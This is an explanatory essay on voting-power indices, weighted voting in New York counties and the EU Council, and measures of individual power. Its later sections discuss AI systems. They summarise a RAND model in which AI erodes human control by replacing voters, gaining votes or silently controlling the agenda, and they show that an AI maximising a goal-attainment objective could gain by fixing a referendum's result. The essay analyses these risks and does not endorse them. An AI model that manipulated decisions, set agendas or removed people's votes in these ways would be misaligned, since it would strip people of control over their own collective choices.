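How much members' power can differ from their share of the votes depends on the index. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, by Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, compares the combined power of members who have several votes with their combined share of the votes. The ratio of power to vote share stays within a small constant bound under the Shapley–Shubik index but has no bound under the Banzhaf index. The paper applies this result to voters who split their votes among false identities.

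Designers therefore have to search for weights. For up to nine members, a computer can list every possible weighted rule and pick the best. Optimisation software can find the best weights for up to about a dozen members. For larger bodies, designers rely on methods that improve the weights step by step but may not find the best ones. De Nijs and Wilmer (2012), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation*, found that one published method often failed to improve on its starting weights and drifted away from the target after a few dozen rounds. Their modified versions got up to 6.5 times closer to the target.

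### What American courts made of the index

Banzhaf's 1965 article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, examined the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, near New York City. Six supervisors cast different numbers of votes, and three of them could never change an outcome.

Most counties in the state had the opposite problem, because each town's supervisor had one vote. In Washington County this gave Kingsbury, with 11,012 residents, the same say as Dresden, with 426. After the US Supreme Court's rulings on equal representation, the county could not keep this arrangement, so it proposed one vote for every 279 residents. This would have given Kingsbury's supervisors 39 votes in total and Dresden's two.

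The New York Court of Appeals, in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), refused to accept this plan, or a similar one from Saratoga County, without proof that it was fair. The court adopted Banzhaf's standard that a legislator's power is the ability to affect the outcome by voting, and that this power should roughly match the legislator's share of the population. A plan would be invalid if it gave 60 per cent of the votes to a legislator representing 60 per cent of the population, because that legislator would have all the power under majority rule. It would also be invalid if a legislator representing 5 per cent of the population could never cast a decisive vote.

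The court distinguished this power from a member's influence over colleagues, which may come from expertise or reputation and need not be equal under the constitution. It also held that nobody could judge a weighted plan without a computer analysis, and that the counties had to provide one.

Judge Breitel dissented, mainly because the ruling required the counties to prove their plans constitutional instead of requiring objectors to prove them unconstitutional. But he still considered a plan "patently defective" if it gave one populous town virtual power to enact or veto legislation through a single representative. The majority's standard contains no such limit, since it depends only on how often each member is decisive.

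Nassau County adopted the court's standard in 1972 and used a computer to set new weights. The two supervisors from Hempstead, the largest town, got 35 votes each. The quota was 71 of the 130 votes for ordinary business and 92 for matters that needed a two-thirds majority.

| Municipality | Votes | Share of population (%) | Banzhaf index, quota 71 (%) | Banzhaf index, quota 92 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
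| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 70 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 50.0 |
| Oyster Bay | 32 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| North Hempstead | 23 | 16.5 | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Long Beach | 3 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

These indices come from counting all the combinations, and they agree with the court records except that the records put Hempstead at 54.6 per cent under the lower quota. The indices match population fairly closely for the large towns. Even so, in *Franklin v. Krause* (1972), the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, objected that Hempstead had over half the population but only 70 votes, one short of a majority. The court also pointed out that Glen Cove had more than three times its fair share of power.

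The index also does not show what happens if Hempstead's two supervisors vote together. The other four members have only 60 votes in total, so nothing could pass without Hempstead, which would need just one ally. As a single bloc, the pair would have a Banzhaf index of 79 per cent.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the index in *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989). On New York City's Board of Estimate, three officials elected citywide had two votes each and the five borough presidents had one each. Brooklyn had 2.23 million residents and Staten Island 352,000, yet their presidents had equal votes.

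The city defended the board with a Banzhaf calculation. Each borough president is pivotal in 48 combinations and each citywide official in 104. The total for all eight members is 552, so a borough president has 8.7 per cent of the power and a citywide official 18.8 per cent. (Eight members can vote in only 256 ways. The total of 552, which the Court described as the number of voting combinations, counts a combination once for every member who is pivotal in it.) The city then divided each official's share by the square root of the number of people the official represented, and added the results for the four officials who represented each citizen. This gave a gap of 30.8 per cent of the ideal between the best- and worst-represented boroughs. Comparing population per representative gave a gap of 132 per cent if only the borough presidents counted, and 78 per cent if the citywide officials did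 too.

The Court ruled against the city and declined to use the index. It agreed with the lower court that the calculation was unrealistic because it ignored partisanship, race and voting habits, and that it described a theoretical board instead of the actual one. It also held that citizens with less representation have lost something of value, whatever their chance of deciding an election. Justice Blackmun, concurring, thought that even a gap of 30.8 per cent was unconstitutional.

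Evidence from real elections supports the Court's rejection of the city's square-root formula. Brooklyn had 6.3 times as many residents as Staten Island, so by that formula a Staten Islander had 2.5 times as much influence over their borough president's vote as a Brooklyn resident had over theirs. The exponent of −0.9 that fits the data of Gelman and colleagues makes this 5.3 times, much closer to the ratio of populations.

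Eight Nassau County voters then challenged their own county's weights. In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York found that the system violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

### The square-root rule and the EU Council

The city's formula comes from Penrose, who turned the square-root law into a rule for designing two-tier bodies. In these, citizens vote within their own states, and each state's delegate casts a bloc of votes for the majority view. As in a US presidential election, a citizen's influence is their chance of deciding the state's position multiplied by the chance that the state's bloc then decides the result.

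Under the square-root law, if one state has four times the population of another, each of its citizens is half as likely to decide the state's position. To give citizens of both states equal influence, the larger state's delegate should have twice the Banzhaf measure. In general, delegates' power should be proportional to the square root of the population they represent.

Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków applied this to the Council of the European Union in 2004. Under their proposal, known as the Jagiellonian compromise, each state's weight is the square root of its population. Germany had 82.5 million people and Malta 0.4 million, so Germany would have had about 14 times Malta's weight with about 200 times its population.

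Square-root weights produce square-root powers only if the quota is right. For the 27 states that were members by 2007, the best quota is about 61.6 per cent of the total weight. This is one standard deviation above the average yes weight when every state votes by coin flip. The average is half the total weight, and the standard deviation is half the square root of the combined population, because each state's squared weight is its population. With populations in millions, the weights add up to about 95.1, so the average is 47.6. The combined population is 484, so the standard deviation is 11.0. The average plus one standard deviation is 58.6, which is 61.6 per cent of 95.1.

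A bell curve is almost a straight line one standard deviation from its centre, and leaving one state out of the total hardly changes the curve's height there. A state is pivotal when the other states' total falls within a certain range, and the chance of this is therefore almost exactly proportional to the state's weight. This proportionality breaks down at a much higher quota.

Poland pressed for the square-root system during the negotiations over the Treaty of Lisbon in 2007. The member states instead chose a double majority, which requires 55 per cent of the states representing 65 per cent of the population.

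The main objection to the square-root rule is that it depends on the coin-flip assumption, which the election data of Gelman and colleagues contradict. Their estimate implies that a delegate's power should be proportional to population raised to the power 0.9. Germany's power would then be about 120 times Malta's instead of 14 times, and square-root weights would be heavily biased towards small states. Napel leaves the choice of assumption to the designers, who may believe that citizens vote independently or may assume it on principle. He adds that Shapley–Shubik indices directly proportional to population also have fairness properties in two-tier bodies.

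### How the Town of Victor got a veto

New York counties that use weighted voting still have to match power to population. In Ontario County, 21 supervisors represent 16 towns and two cities that have several supervisors each. The county commissioned one of the researchers on a 2026 study by de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, to calculate separate weights for votes that need a simple majority, three fifths, two thirds or three quarters.

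The program starts with weights equal to population shares. At each step it picks a supervisor at random, favouring those whose power is furthest from the target, and moves that supervisor's weight a little in the direction that should narrow the gap. It stops after 1,000 steps in a row without improvement. For the three-quarters quota, the final differences between power and population share added up to about one hundredth of a percentage point over all 21 supervisors.

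The weights were strangely out of proportion to population. Victor, the largest town, has 14.1 per cent of the population but got 26.6 per cent of the weight, while Farmington, the next largest, has 12.6 per cent and got 11.6 per cent.

| Quota | Victor's weight (%) | Victor's Banzhaf index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 13.2 | 14.1 |
| 3/5 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 2/3 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| 3/4 | 26.6 | 14.1 |

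The other 20 supervisors together hold 73.4 per cent of the weight, less than the required three quarters, so nothing can pass without Victor. Judge Breitel described this defect in 1967, and the county would have produced it by following the majority's instructions exactly.

This happens because the index assumes that everyone flips a coin, so the yes votes usually come to about half the weight and rarely reach three quarters. When they do, nearly all the large towns must have voted yes, so each of them is almost as indispensable as the largest. Under unanimity, all 21 supervisors have a veto, so each has 4.8 per cent of the power whatever their weights. At three quarters, weights equal to population would give Victor only about 11 per cent of the power, barely more than Farmington, so the computer adds weight until Victor's index reaches 14.1.

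The reasoning behind the EU's 61.6 per cent quota also gives the quota at which the distortion should begin. For Ontario County, with weights equal to population, this is one standard deviation above the average, or 63.5 per cent. This fits the table, where Victor's weight passes its population share between quotas of three fifths and two thirds.

The index does not reflect Victor's veto, because blocking a proposal that would probably have failed anyway adds little to the score. With the new weights and coin-flip voting, about 6 per cent of proposals would pass and Victor would be pivotal about one time in eight. Coleman's two measures show the veto more clearly. Victor's power to prevent action is 1, the highest possible, and its power to initiate action is only about 0.07.

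### Matching the chance of a yes to the quota

De Raaij and colleagues propose the adaptive Banzhaf index, which counts the same pivotal cases as the ordinary index but assumes that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the quota. With a three-quarters quota, for example, it assumes that each member votes yes three times in four.

In one example, three members have 25, 25 and 50 per cent of the weight, the quota is 60 per cent, and each member independently votes yes with probability 0.6. The first member is pivotal only if the third votes yes and the second votes no, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second member has the same probability of being pivotal. The third is pivotal unless both of the others vote no, which gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. After rescaling, the indices are 18, 18 and 64 per cent, compared with 20, 20 and 60 on the ordinary index.

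The study's main argument is that power matters when a vote is close. If members say yes half the time and a proposal needs three quarters of the votes, close votes hardly ever happen, and the index depends on a few unlikely combinations of votes. If members say yes three quarters of the time, the average total of yes votes equals the quota, and close votes are as common as they can be. One could also argue that people who need three quarters of the votes rarely propose something that each member is only 50% likely to support. The study doesn't test this against real voting records.

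The mathematical support comes from Penrose's claim that in a large body with no dominant member, the ratio of two members' powers approaches the ratio of their weights. Lindner and Machover proved this limit theorem in 2004 for the ordinary Banzhaf measure with a quota of one half, and conjectured that it held for other quotas. Lindner and Owen found counterexamples in 2007, but nobody knew what the ratio approached in general.

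De Raaij and colleagues worked it out for bodies in which the weights are whole numbers below some fixed limit, each weight makes up a stable share of the membership, and the weights that keep recurring have no common factor. With fair coins, their formula for the powers of members with weights a and b simplifies to

power of a / power of b → (rᵃ − 1)(rᵇ + 1) / [(rᵇ − 1)(rᵃ + 1)]

Here, a yes total near the quota is r times as likely as the total one vote higher. If the quota is one half, r approaches 1 and the ratio approaches a/b. Above one half, r is greater than 1 and heavy members get less than their proportional share of power. In a body with two one-vote members for every two-vote member and a quota of four fifths, r is about 2.64, and a two-vote member has only 1.66 times the power of a one-vote member. As the quota approaches unanimity, r grows without limit and the ratio approaches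 1.

If members instead vote yes with a probability equal to the quota, then at every quota the probabilities near it are flat, r is 1, and power is proportional to weight. De Raaij and colleagues prove that no other index that treats members alike and assumes they vote independently has this property.

Their second theorem concerns bodies with a few large members and an "ocean" of tiny ones, like the companies in Leech's study. Suppose one member has 20 per cent of the weight, tiny members share the other 80 per cent, and the quota is 75 per cent. If each member votes yes with probability one half, the ocean supplies about 40 per cent and the large member can raise this only to 60, so the large member's index falls towards zero as the ocean's members become smaller and more numerous. If each votes yes with probability three quarters, the ocean supplies about 60 per cent and the large member's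 vote almost always decides the outcome. Leech's evidence that large shareholders have far more power than their share of the votes came from companies with a quota of one half, where the ordinary index already performs well. The adaptive index would give the same kind of result at any quota.

The Shapley–Shubik index also makes power proportional to weight in large bodies, at every quota short of unanimity. Straffin showed that it equals a voter's chance of being pivotal, averaged over every possible probability of a yes vote. In a large body with no dominant member, almost all of that average comes from probabilities near the quota, so the adaptive index should give similar shares. A county could therefore avoid most of the distortion by using the Shapley–Shubik index. De Raaij and colleagues prefer their adaptive index because they accept that the Shapley–Shubik index measures a share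 of a prize, a view that Napel's budget example weakens.

### Tests on New York counties, and what remains open

De Raaij and colleagues calculated weights for all 16 New York counties that use weighted voting, with a quota of three quarters. Under the ordinary index, the largest town got more weight than its population share in every county, and sometimes more than twice as much. In seven counties it got a veto although its population share was below 25 per cent. Under the adaptive index, the largest town got slightly less weight than its population share in every county, and the differences were much smaller. In Ontario County, Victor's weight stayed close to its population share until the quota reached about 86 per cent, where 14.1 per cent of the votes is enough for a veto anyway.

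Hamilton County has only nine towns, few enough for exact optimisation, which can check whether the search missed better weights without a veto. The best possible weights under the ordinary index gave the largest town, Indian Lake, even more weight than the search had. The adaptive index matched power to population less closely in Hamilton County, with a smallest possible gap of 0.062, compared with 0.024 for the ordinary index. Indian Lake has 26.7 per cent of the population, enough for a veto, but its adaptive weight was just below 25 per cent.

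Weights chosen with the adaptive index can still give a member an undeserved veto. De Raaij and colleagues prove that for any quota above one half, and any fixed probability of a yes vote, there are bodies in which the best weights give a veto to a member with an arbitrarily small target. They conjecture that such cases almost never arise when the probability equals the quota.

One of their constructions, with numbers added, shows how this can happen. The quota is 75 per cent, and each member votes yes three times in four. One member has half the weight, another has a sixth, and a vast number of tiny members share the remaining third. The tiny members' yes votes supply about 25 per cent of the weight, which together with the largest member's 50 per cent brings the total to about the quota. A single tiny vote can then decide the outcome when the largest member votes yes and the middle one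 votes no. As the number of tiny members grows, the sum of their chances of being pivotal keeps growing, so the largest member's share of the total shrinks towards zero. Yet the largest member has a veto and is pivotal 87.5 per cent of the time. Rescaling hides the veto, while the raw measure would show most of that member's influence. For Victor, by contrast, even the raw measure is only about one in eight.

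Another conceptual difficulty is that the adaptive index depends on more than the list of winning coalitions. Raising the quota in the three-member example from 60 to 70 per cent leaves the winning coalitions unchanged, but the indices change from 18, 18 and 64 per cent to 16, 16 and 68. De Raaij and colleagues reply that the law usually fixes the quota in advance, and that the freedom to change it without changing which coalitions win disappears as bodies grow. This is a fair answer for a county board choosing weights, but a less satisfactory one for comparing members' power under different small constitutions.

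### The International Monetary Fund

At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, executive directors cast weighted votes on behalf of member countries, and some decisions require an 85 per cent majority. De Raaij and colleagues cite Leech's finding from 2002 that the United States had 17.5 per cent of the votes but only 6.5 per cent of the Banzhaf power at this quota. Leech estimated that the United States would need 67.5 per cent of the votes to raise its power to 17.5 per cent.

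The score of 6.5 per cent is a misleading measure of what the United States can do. Any member with more than 15 per cent of the votes can block an 85 per cent majority alone, so the United States already had a veto. More votes would make it easier for the United States to get proposals passed but could not increase its power to block them. Leech and Machover argued in 2003 that, similarly, if Germany's power in the EU Council had to match a fixed target, its weight would approach 100 per cent as the quota approached unanimity.

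### Sharing out votes or resources by algorithm

An AI system that divides votes or money among people could make the mistakes of the 1958 council and the Ontario County calculation. The simpler mistake is to assume that giving people resources gives them influence. Suppose six people hold 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 units of money and can fund a shared project that costs 12, with each person contributing everything or nothing. Like Luxembourg's vote, the contribution of the person with one unit never decides the outcome. Giving that person a second unit would help them, and so would lowering the cost to 11. This problem doesn't arise when people spend their money separately on things they can afford alone, so an AI system would need to consider which kind of spending the money is for.

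The Ontario County mistake is harder to notice because the calculation works as its designers intended. An AI system that adjusts weights until everyone's power score reaches its target could give one person a veto and report an almost perfect fit. Measuring influence in bits doesn't prevent this. When the other votes are unknown, Victor's supervisor has about 0.07 bits of empowerment. A member of a five-person committee with equal votes has more, 0.104 bits, even though that member can't block anything alone.

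Checking for vetoes is much easier than calculating the scores, because it takes only one subtraction per member to see whether the others can still reach the quota without them. An AI system could also report Coleman's power to prevent action next to the overall score, which would show Victor at 1. People would still need to tell it which vetoes they want. They usually welcome a veto over what happens to their own home, but Judge Breitel called the same veto over a county budget defective.

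## Scoring a voter whose vote was not needed

Victor's veto added little to its Banzhaf index because most of the proposals it could block would have failed anyway. In a landslide, every individual vote is similarly unnecessary. Suppose nine people decide by simple majority and all vote yes. If any one of them had voted no, the proposal would still have passed by 8 votes to 1. Nobody was pivotal, although the nine together plainly decided the result.

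A member whose vote was not needed in a landslide still has voting power under the rule. The other eight members split four against four in 70 of their 256 possible combinations, so each member's β is 0.273, an average in which the landslide is one of many cases. But if close votes never occur, as in Wilmers' example of five voters, the average over the votes that do occur is zero.

Some voting theorists accept that a voter whose vote was not needed scores zero. Others count how often a voter is on the winning side, give partial credit for votes that helped, or score groups instead of single voters.

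### Accepting the zero

In *Groups Can Make a Difference*, Beisbart (2008) explains why such a voter scores zero before proposing an alternative. Voting power is the opportunity to change a result by voting, and whether a voter has that opportunity depends on the other votes. A fast swimmer with no pool nearby has the ability to swim a hundred metres in a minute but not the opportunity. Similarly, each of the nine voters was free to vote no, but the other eight votes left no opportunity to change the result.

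Machover argues more formally that if a voter's choice is independent of everyone else's, β is the rate at which the chance of passing rises with that voter's probability of voting yes, however much the other voters depend on one another. In the body of nine, a lobbyist who makes one member 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes raises the chance of passing by 2.7 points. If β were zero, the lobbying would not change that chance. Zero is therefore the right score for the purpose of deciding whether to vote or whom to persuade.

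A score of zero is a worse answer if the question is who brought about the result. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh gives the example of two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Neither made a difference, because the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway, but each helped to cause the death. Abizadeh argues that a unanimous vote is similar, because each voter helps to cause the result even when there are more votes than it needed.

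### Success and luck

Penrose started from success, the probability that a voter gets the result they voted for. All nine voters in the unanimous vote succeeded, so each scores 1 for that vote.

If everyone flips a fair coin, success contains the same information as β. With probability β the voter is pivotal, and the result then always matches the vote. Otherwise the others have already settled the result, and the voter's coin matches it half the time. So

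success = β + (1 − β)/2 = ½ + β/2

which gives 0.637 for a member of the nine.

Machover points out that this formula requires only that the voter says yes half the time, independently of the others, whose votes can depend on one another in any way. Kirsch states that the formula holds only under coin-flip voting. The two statements are compatible because if every voter meets Machover's conditions, all combinations of votes are equally likely, which is coin-flip voting.

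When voters share a common tendency, success and β can move in opposite directions. In the model behind the Shapley–Shubik index, where everyone shares an unknown probability of voting yes, Kirsch's results give each of the nine a success rate of 0.778, up from 0.637, while their chance of being pivotal falls from 0.273 to 0.111. The success rate stays at about three quarters however large the electorate is. Because voters in this model tend to agree, they win more often and their own votes are less often decisive.

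Success can't separate voters from spectators, since someone in the public gallery who agreed with all nine members also got the result they wanted. According to Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, the political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished power from luck and held that cases in which "desired outcomes occur with no intervention" are no evidence of an agent's power.

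The formula for success makes this distinction easy to apply to coin-flip voting. A member of the nine succeeds with probability 0.637, of which 0.273 comes from being pivotal and 0.363 from luck. The distinction matters more for lasting divisions. Suppose six of the nine always vote together against the other three. Nobody is ever pivotal, so on Barry's view the three are unlucky, but none of them has less power than any single member of the six.

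### Partial credit

Abizadeh rejects that conclusion. He argues that members of permanent minorities, such as Black Americans or French-speaking Canadians, have less voting power than others even when their votes have equal formal weight, because voters have more power when more people vote with them. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, offer a measure that reflects this.

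The recursive measure scores a voter in each combination of votes. A voter on the losing side gets 0, and a pivotal voter gets 1. Any other voter on the winning side gets the average of that voter's own scores in the combinations reached by switching one winning-side vote without changing the result.

For a 9–0 vote, the neighbouring combinations are the nine possible 8–1 votes. A given voter is still on the winning side in eight of them and is the one who switched in the ninth, so their score is 8/9 of the score for a winner in an 8–1 vote. That score is 7/8 of the score in a 7–2 vote, and so on down to 5–4, where every winner is pivotal and scores 1. Multiplying the steps gives

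8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/9

Abizadeh and Vetta interpret the score as a probability in a random walk. If the winning votes in a 9–0 decision switch one at a time, in random order, until only five are left, each voter has a 5/9 chance of being among the last five, and so of becoming pivotal. In the 6–3 vote, each of the six winning voters scores 5/6 and each of the three losing voters scores 0.

To score a voting rule, the recursive measure averages these scores over all combinations of votes. In the committee [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], A gets 0.925 and each small member gets 0.306, while their β values are 0.875 and 0.125. The average always lies between β and success, because pivotal voters get full credit, other winners get some or none, and losers get none.

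Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, support the recursive measure with a list of conditions that any reasonable measure should meet. For example, only a voter who is never pivotal should score zero, and a bloc should have at least as much power as any one of its members had before joining. The recursive measure meets these and several others. It also meets all five conditions that they propose for voters with a veto, while the Banzhaf measure fails four of the five and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two. Abizadeh and Vetta designed the measure and also chose the five conditions, so these results are better evidence that the measure fits their idea of power than that the idea is right.

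One objection is that only the group as a whole caused the unanimous result. The example of the assassins is a good reply, because few people would say that neither of them killed anyone. Barry's distinction supports a stronger objection. A member of the permanent majority of six gets 5/6 because five other people agree with them, and the result would stay the same if that member changed their mind.

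Partial credit also barely depends on the size of the electorate. Under simple majority with equal votes and an odd number of voters, the winners' scores add up to the number of votes needed, which is five in the body of nine. Each member's average is therefore 5/9 under any model that treats voters alike, whether they vote by coin flip or tend to vote together. In a referendum with 1,000,001 voters, the average is still just over one half. The recursive measure thus avoids the disputes over probability models that make β so uncertain in large electorates, but its value of about one half greatly overstates a citizen's chance of affecting the result.

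Partial credit seems better suited to dividing responsibility for a past outcome. Machover, a leading defender of the pivotal measure, treated this as a separate question and proposed a separate measure of how much each voter causally contributed to a single vote that had passed (Machover 2008).

### How many allies a voter needs

Beisbart's own proposal ranks each voter by the size of the smallest group, including that voter, that could have changed the result by switching votes. A pivotal voter could have changed it alone and has rank 1. After the 9–0 vote, each voter would have needed four others to switch too, so each has rank 5. Beisbart compares this to buying a house with a friend when neither can afford it alone.

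If each of the nine voters flips a coin, a given voter has rank 1 with probability 0.273, rank 2 with probability 0.438 and rank 3 with probability 0.219. Ranks 4 and 5 together have the remaining probability of 0.07. In Wilmers' example, where nobody is ever pivotal, each voter has rank 2 two thirds of the time and rank 3 otherwise.

| Score | Each voter in a 9–0 vote | Each winner in a 6–3 vote | Each loser in a 6–3 vote |
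|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recursive measure | 5/9 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Beisbart's rank (1 is best) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks don't combine into a single number. Beisbart shows that one voter may be pivotal more often than another but less often able to change the result with at most one ally, so neither has more power overall. A more serious problem is that no voter is powerless at every rank. Luxembourg's vote in the 1958 council could never change the result, but Luxembourg would have rank 2 whenever some other member was pivotal, because the two of them together could change it. The recursive measure correctly gives Luxembourg zero.

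### When votes depend on one another

A voter who is not pivotal may still influence the result by changing how other people vote. *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2008) measures this influence by how much the chance of passing would have changed if the voter had voted the other way, including any effect on other votes. The paper compares this measure to the average effect of a medical treatment, which depends on how the same patients would have fared without it.

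In one example, three judges decide by majority. A leader votes yes half the time, a follower copies the leader's vote nine times in ten, and the third judge votes independently.

- When the leader votes no, the proposal passes only if both others vote yes, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the leader had voted yes, the follower would probably have done so too, and the chance of passing would have been 0.95. The leader scores 0.9.
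- When the follower votes no, the chance of passing is also 0.05. If the follower had voted yes, the leader's vote would have stayed the same, and the chance would have been 0.55. The follower scores 0.5.
- The third judge matters only when the other two disagree, and scores 0.1.

Suppose instead that the first two judges agree just as often because they share political views, and neither follows the other. The voting records would look the same, but the first two judges would each score 0.5, while the third would still score 0.1.

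Bovens and Beisbart accept that, in a reasonable sense of the word, a judge has more influence in a court where a like-minded colleague reliably votes the same way. They don't measure influence in that sense, because the colleague wouldn't follow if the judge switched sides. If the three judges' scores are rescaled to add up to one, the judge's share does rise as the two agree more often, from 33 per cent when the votes are independent to 45 per cent here. But the judge's own score is the same in both cases, and the share rises only because the third judge has lost influence.

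If one of the nine voters leads and the other eight always copy, the leader scores 1 for the unanimous vote and the others score 0. If the nine agree only because they share the same politics, everyone scores 0, as on the pivotal measure. The counterfactual measure therefore reveals hidden leaders but still gives every voter 0 in an ordinary landslide.

In *How to make a difference*, Beisbart and Bovens (2009) later argued that the causal reading of "had the vote been different" is more plausible than one that holds all the other votes fixed. Like empowerment, the causal reading requires knowing who influences whom. Beisbart left causes out of the ranks partly because this information is often very hard to get.

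### Counting decisive coalitions

In the body of nine, any five members can decide the result by voting together. There are 126 such groups, and they have this power however the members actually vote, so a landslide doesn't affect a score based on them. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses decisive coalitions, meaning groups that can decide the result, to track what happens to human control as AI systems take part in collective decisions.

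Moon and Boudreaux's model, published by the American research organisation RAND, has three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones (those that would stop being decisive if any member left), and who belongs to the minimal ones. Moon and Boudreaux also distinguish three ways in which AI can reduce human agency, and the nine-member body can illustrate each of them.

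Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part. If an automated process replaces six of the nine voters and leaves three to decide by majority, two people can fix the result instead of five. Each remaining member's β rises from 0.273 to 0.5, so judging by individual scores, their position would seem to have improved.

AI enfranchisement means that AI systems become members. If four AI members join the nine people, a majority is seven, and a decisive coalition can contain as few as three people. If ten join, a majority is ten, so the AI members can decide alone and the nine people can't. Under coin-flip voting, each person's β falls from 0.273 with no AI members to 0.226 with four and 0.185 with ten. Each person's score therefore falls by only about a third, even though the people have lost all ability to decide together.

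Agenda control means that an AI system chooses which options people vote on. All 126 human coalitions remain decisive between the options they see, but none can choose an option that the AI system has left out. A coalition count reflects this only if it covers every alternative that could have reached the vote. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the missing options.

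The model also defines an end state of agency erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse it: the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. But Moon and Boudreaux define the end state without reference to AI. A human dictator would also meet the definition, so the warning about AI depends on the metric that records who the coalition's members are.

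Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, regular monitoring of who belongs to decisive coalitions, and checks on whether organisations could still restore human decision-making. In June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to apply the model to new AI systems.

Coalition counts overstate power when people can't act together. Any 500,001 of 1,000,001 voters can decide a referendum, but they have no practical way to coordinate. The political theorist Peter Morriss argued that a group's power depends on whether its members can do so. Beisbart leaves coordination out, arguing that measures of individual power ignore similar practical obstacles. The counts can also miss a loss of control that leaves the formal rule unchanged. For example, nine people who approve every AI recommendation still hold all the votes. Boudreaux suggests also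 tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI system handles.

### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham's proposed objective for AI systems scores people individually, so it also has to score people whose votes aren't needed. An AI system using it first estimates, for each goal a person could have, the probability that they would attain the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm:

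goal-attainment power = log₂ Σ (probability of attaining goal g)²

Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. To favour reliability, Heitzig and Potham require a person's power to rise when some probability of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This axiom forces the exponent on the success probabilities above 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice. With an exponent of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each are worth 0 bits.

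A voter's possible goals, in the simplest case, are that the proposal passes and that it fails. If the rule treats yes and no alike and the others flip coins, the voter attains either goal with probability ½ + β/2, which is the voter's success rate. Without discounting, the score is

log₂ [2 × (½ + β/2)²] = 2 log₂(1 + β) − 1

| Person | β | Empowerment, other votes unknown (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
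|---|---|---|---|
| A in the five-member committee | 0.875 | 0.663 | 0.81 |
| Member of the body of nine | 0.273 | 0.055 | −0.30 |
| Small member of the five-member committee | 0.125 | 0.011 | −0.66 |
| Person without a vote, result a coin toss | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Person without a vote, result certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A powerless person scores −1 if the result is a coin toss, because each goal has a probability of one half and the squares of these probabilities add up to one half. If the result is certain, one goal has a probability of 1 and the other 0, so the score is 0. Goal-attainment power is therefore higher when the result is more predictable, even if the person has no influence. This is why the last person in the table outscores two people who have real votes.

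An AI system that maximised this score could have reason to fix a result in advance. Under the same assumptions, fixing the result raises the score of everyone whose β is below 0.414. In a referendum where a million people vote by coin flip, cancelling the vote and announcing a result would raise each citizen's score by almost one bit.

Heitzig and Potham's own version avoids negative scores by requiring that at least one possible goal is already attained in every state of the world. Adding the goal "the matter is still undecided" to the example raises the powerless voter's two scores from −1 and 0 to 0.58 and 1, so the certain result still scores higher.

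The effect comes from the exponent. The probabilities of attaining the two goals always add up to 1 + β, which is also the expected size of the voter's menu in Basteck and Lojkine's method. With an exponent of 1, a voter's score would therefore be log₂(1 + β), and every powerless person would score 0. Heitzig and Potham justify their reliability axiom by noting that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. This is convincing for people who have a choice, but the axiom also applies to people who have none.

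Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could measure a group's power by its chances of attaining shared goals. The million voters acting together can bring about either result, so their group score is 1 bit. Cancelling the referendum reduces this to 0, a loss that none of the individual scores reflects.

### From attaining goals to revealing them

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect goal-attainment power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the number of bits that an observer who watches what happens learns about which goal the person was pursuing. They prove a chain of inequalities:

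floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information that the person's actual behaviour sends ≤ empowerment

The lower bound exists because when someone reliably attains their goals, an observer can easily guess those goals by seeing which ones came about. Fano's inequality converts the accuracy of these guesses into a minimum number of bits. The upper bound exists because empowerment maximises over patterns of action that include the person's actual behaviour, so that behaviour can't send more information than the maximum.

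For a yes-or-no vote under a symmetric rule, all four quantities in the chain are equal. If A is equally likely to want either result and votes accordingly, each is 0.663 bits, using an exponent of 1 for the floor. The quantities can differ in richer settings, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two cases in which one is large while the one below it is zero.

In the first case, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides which of two interfaces will work. One is a board of seven switches that no goal depends on. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives eight options per move and 9 bits of empowerment over the three moves, but they cannot attain any goal. The other interface lets them attain any of the four goals with certainty. Its goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals, but its empowerment is only 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised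 empowerment would choose the switches.

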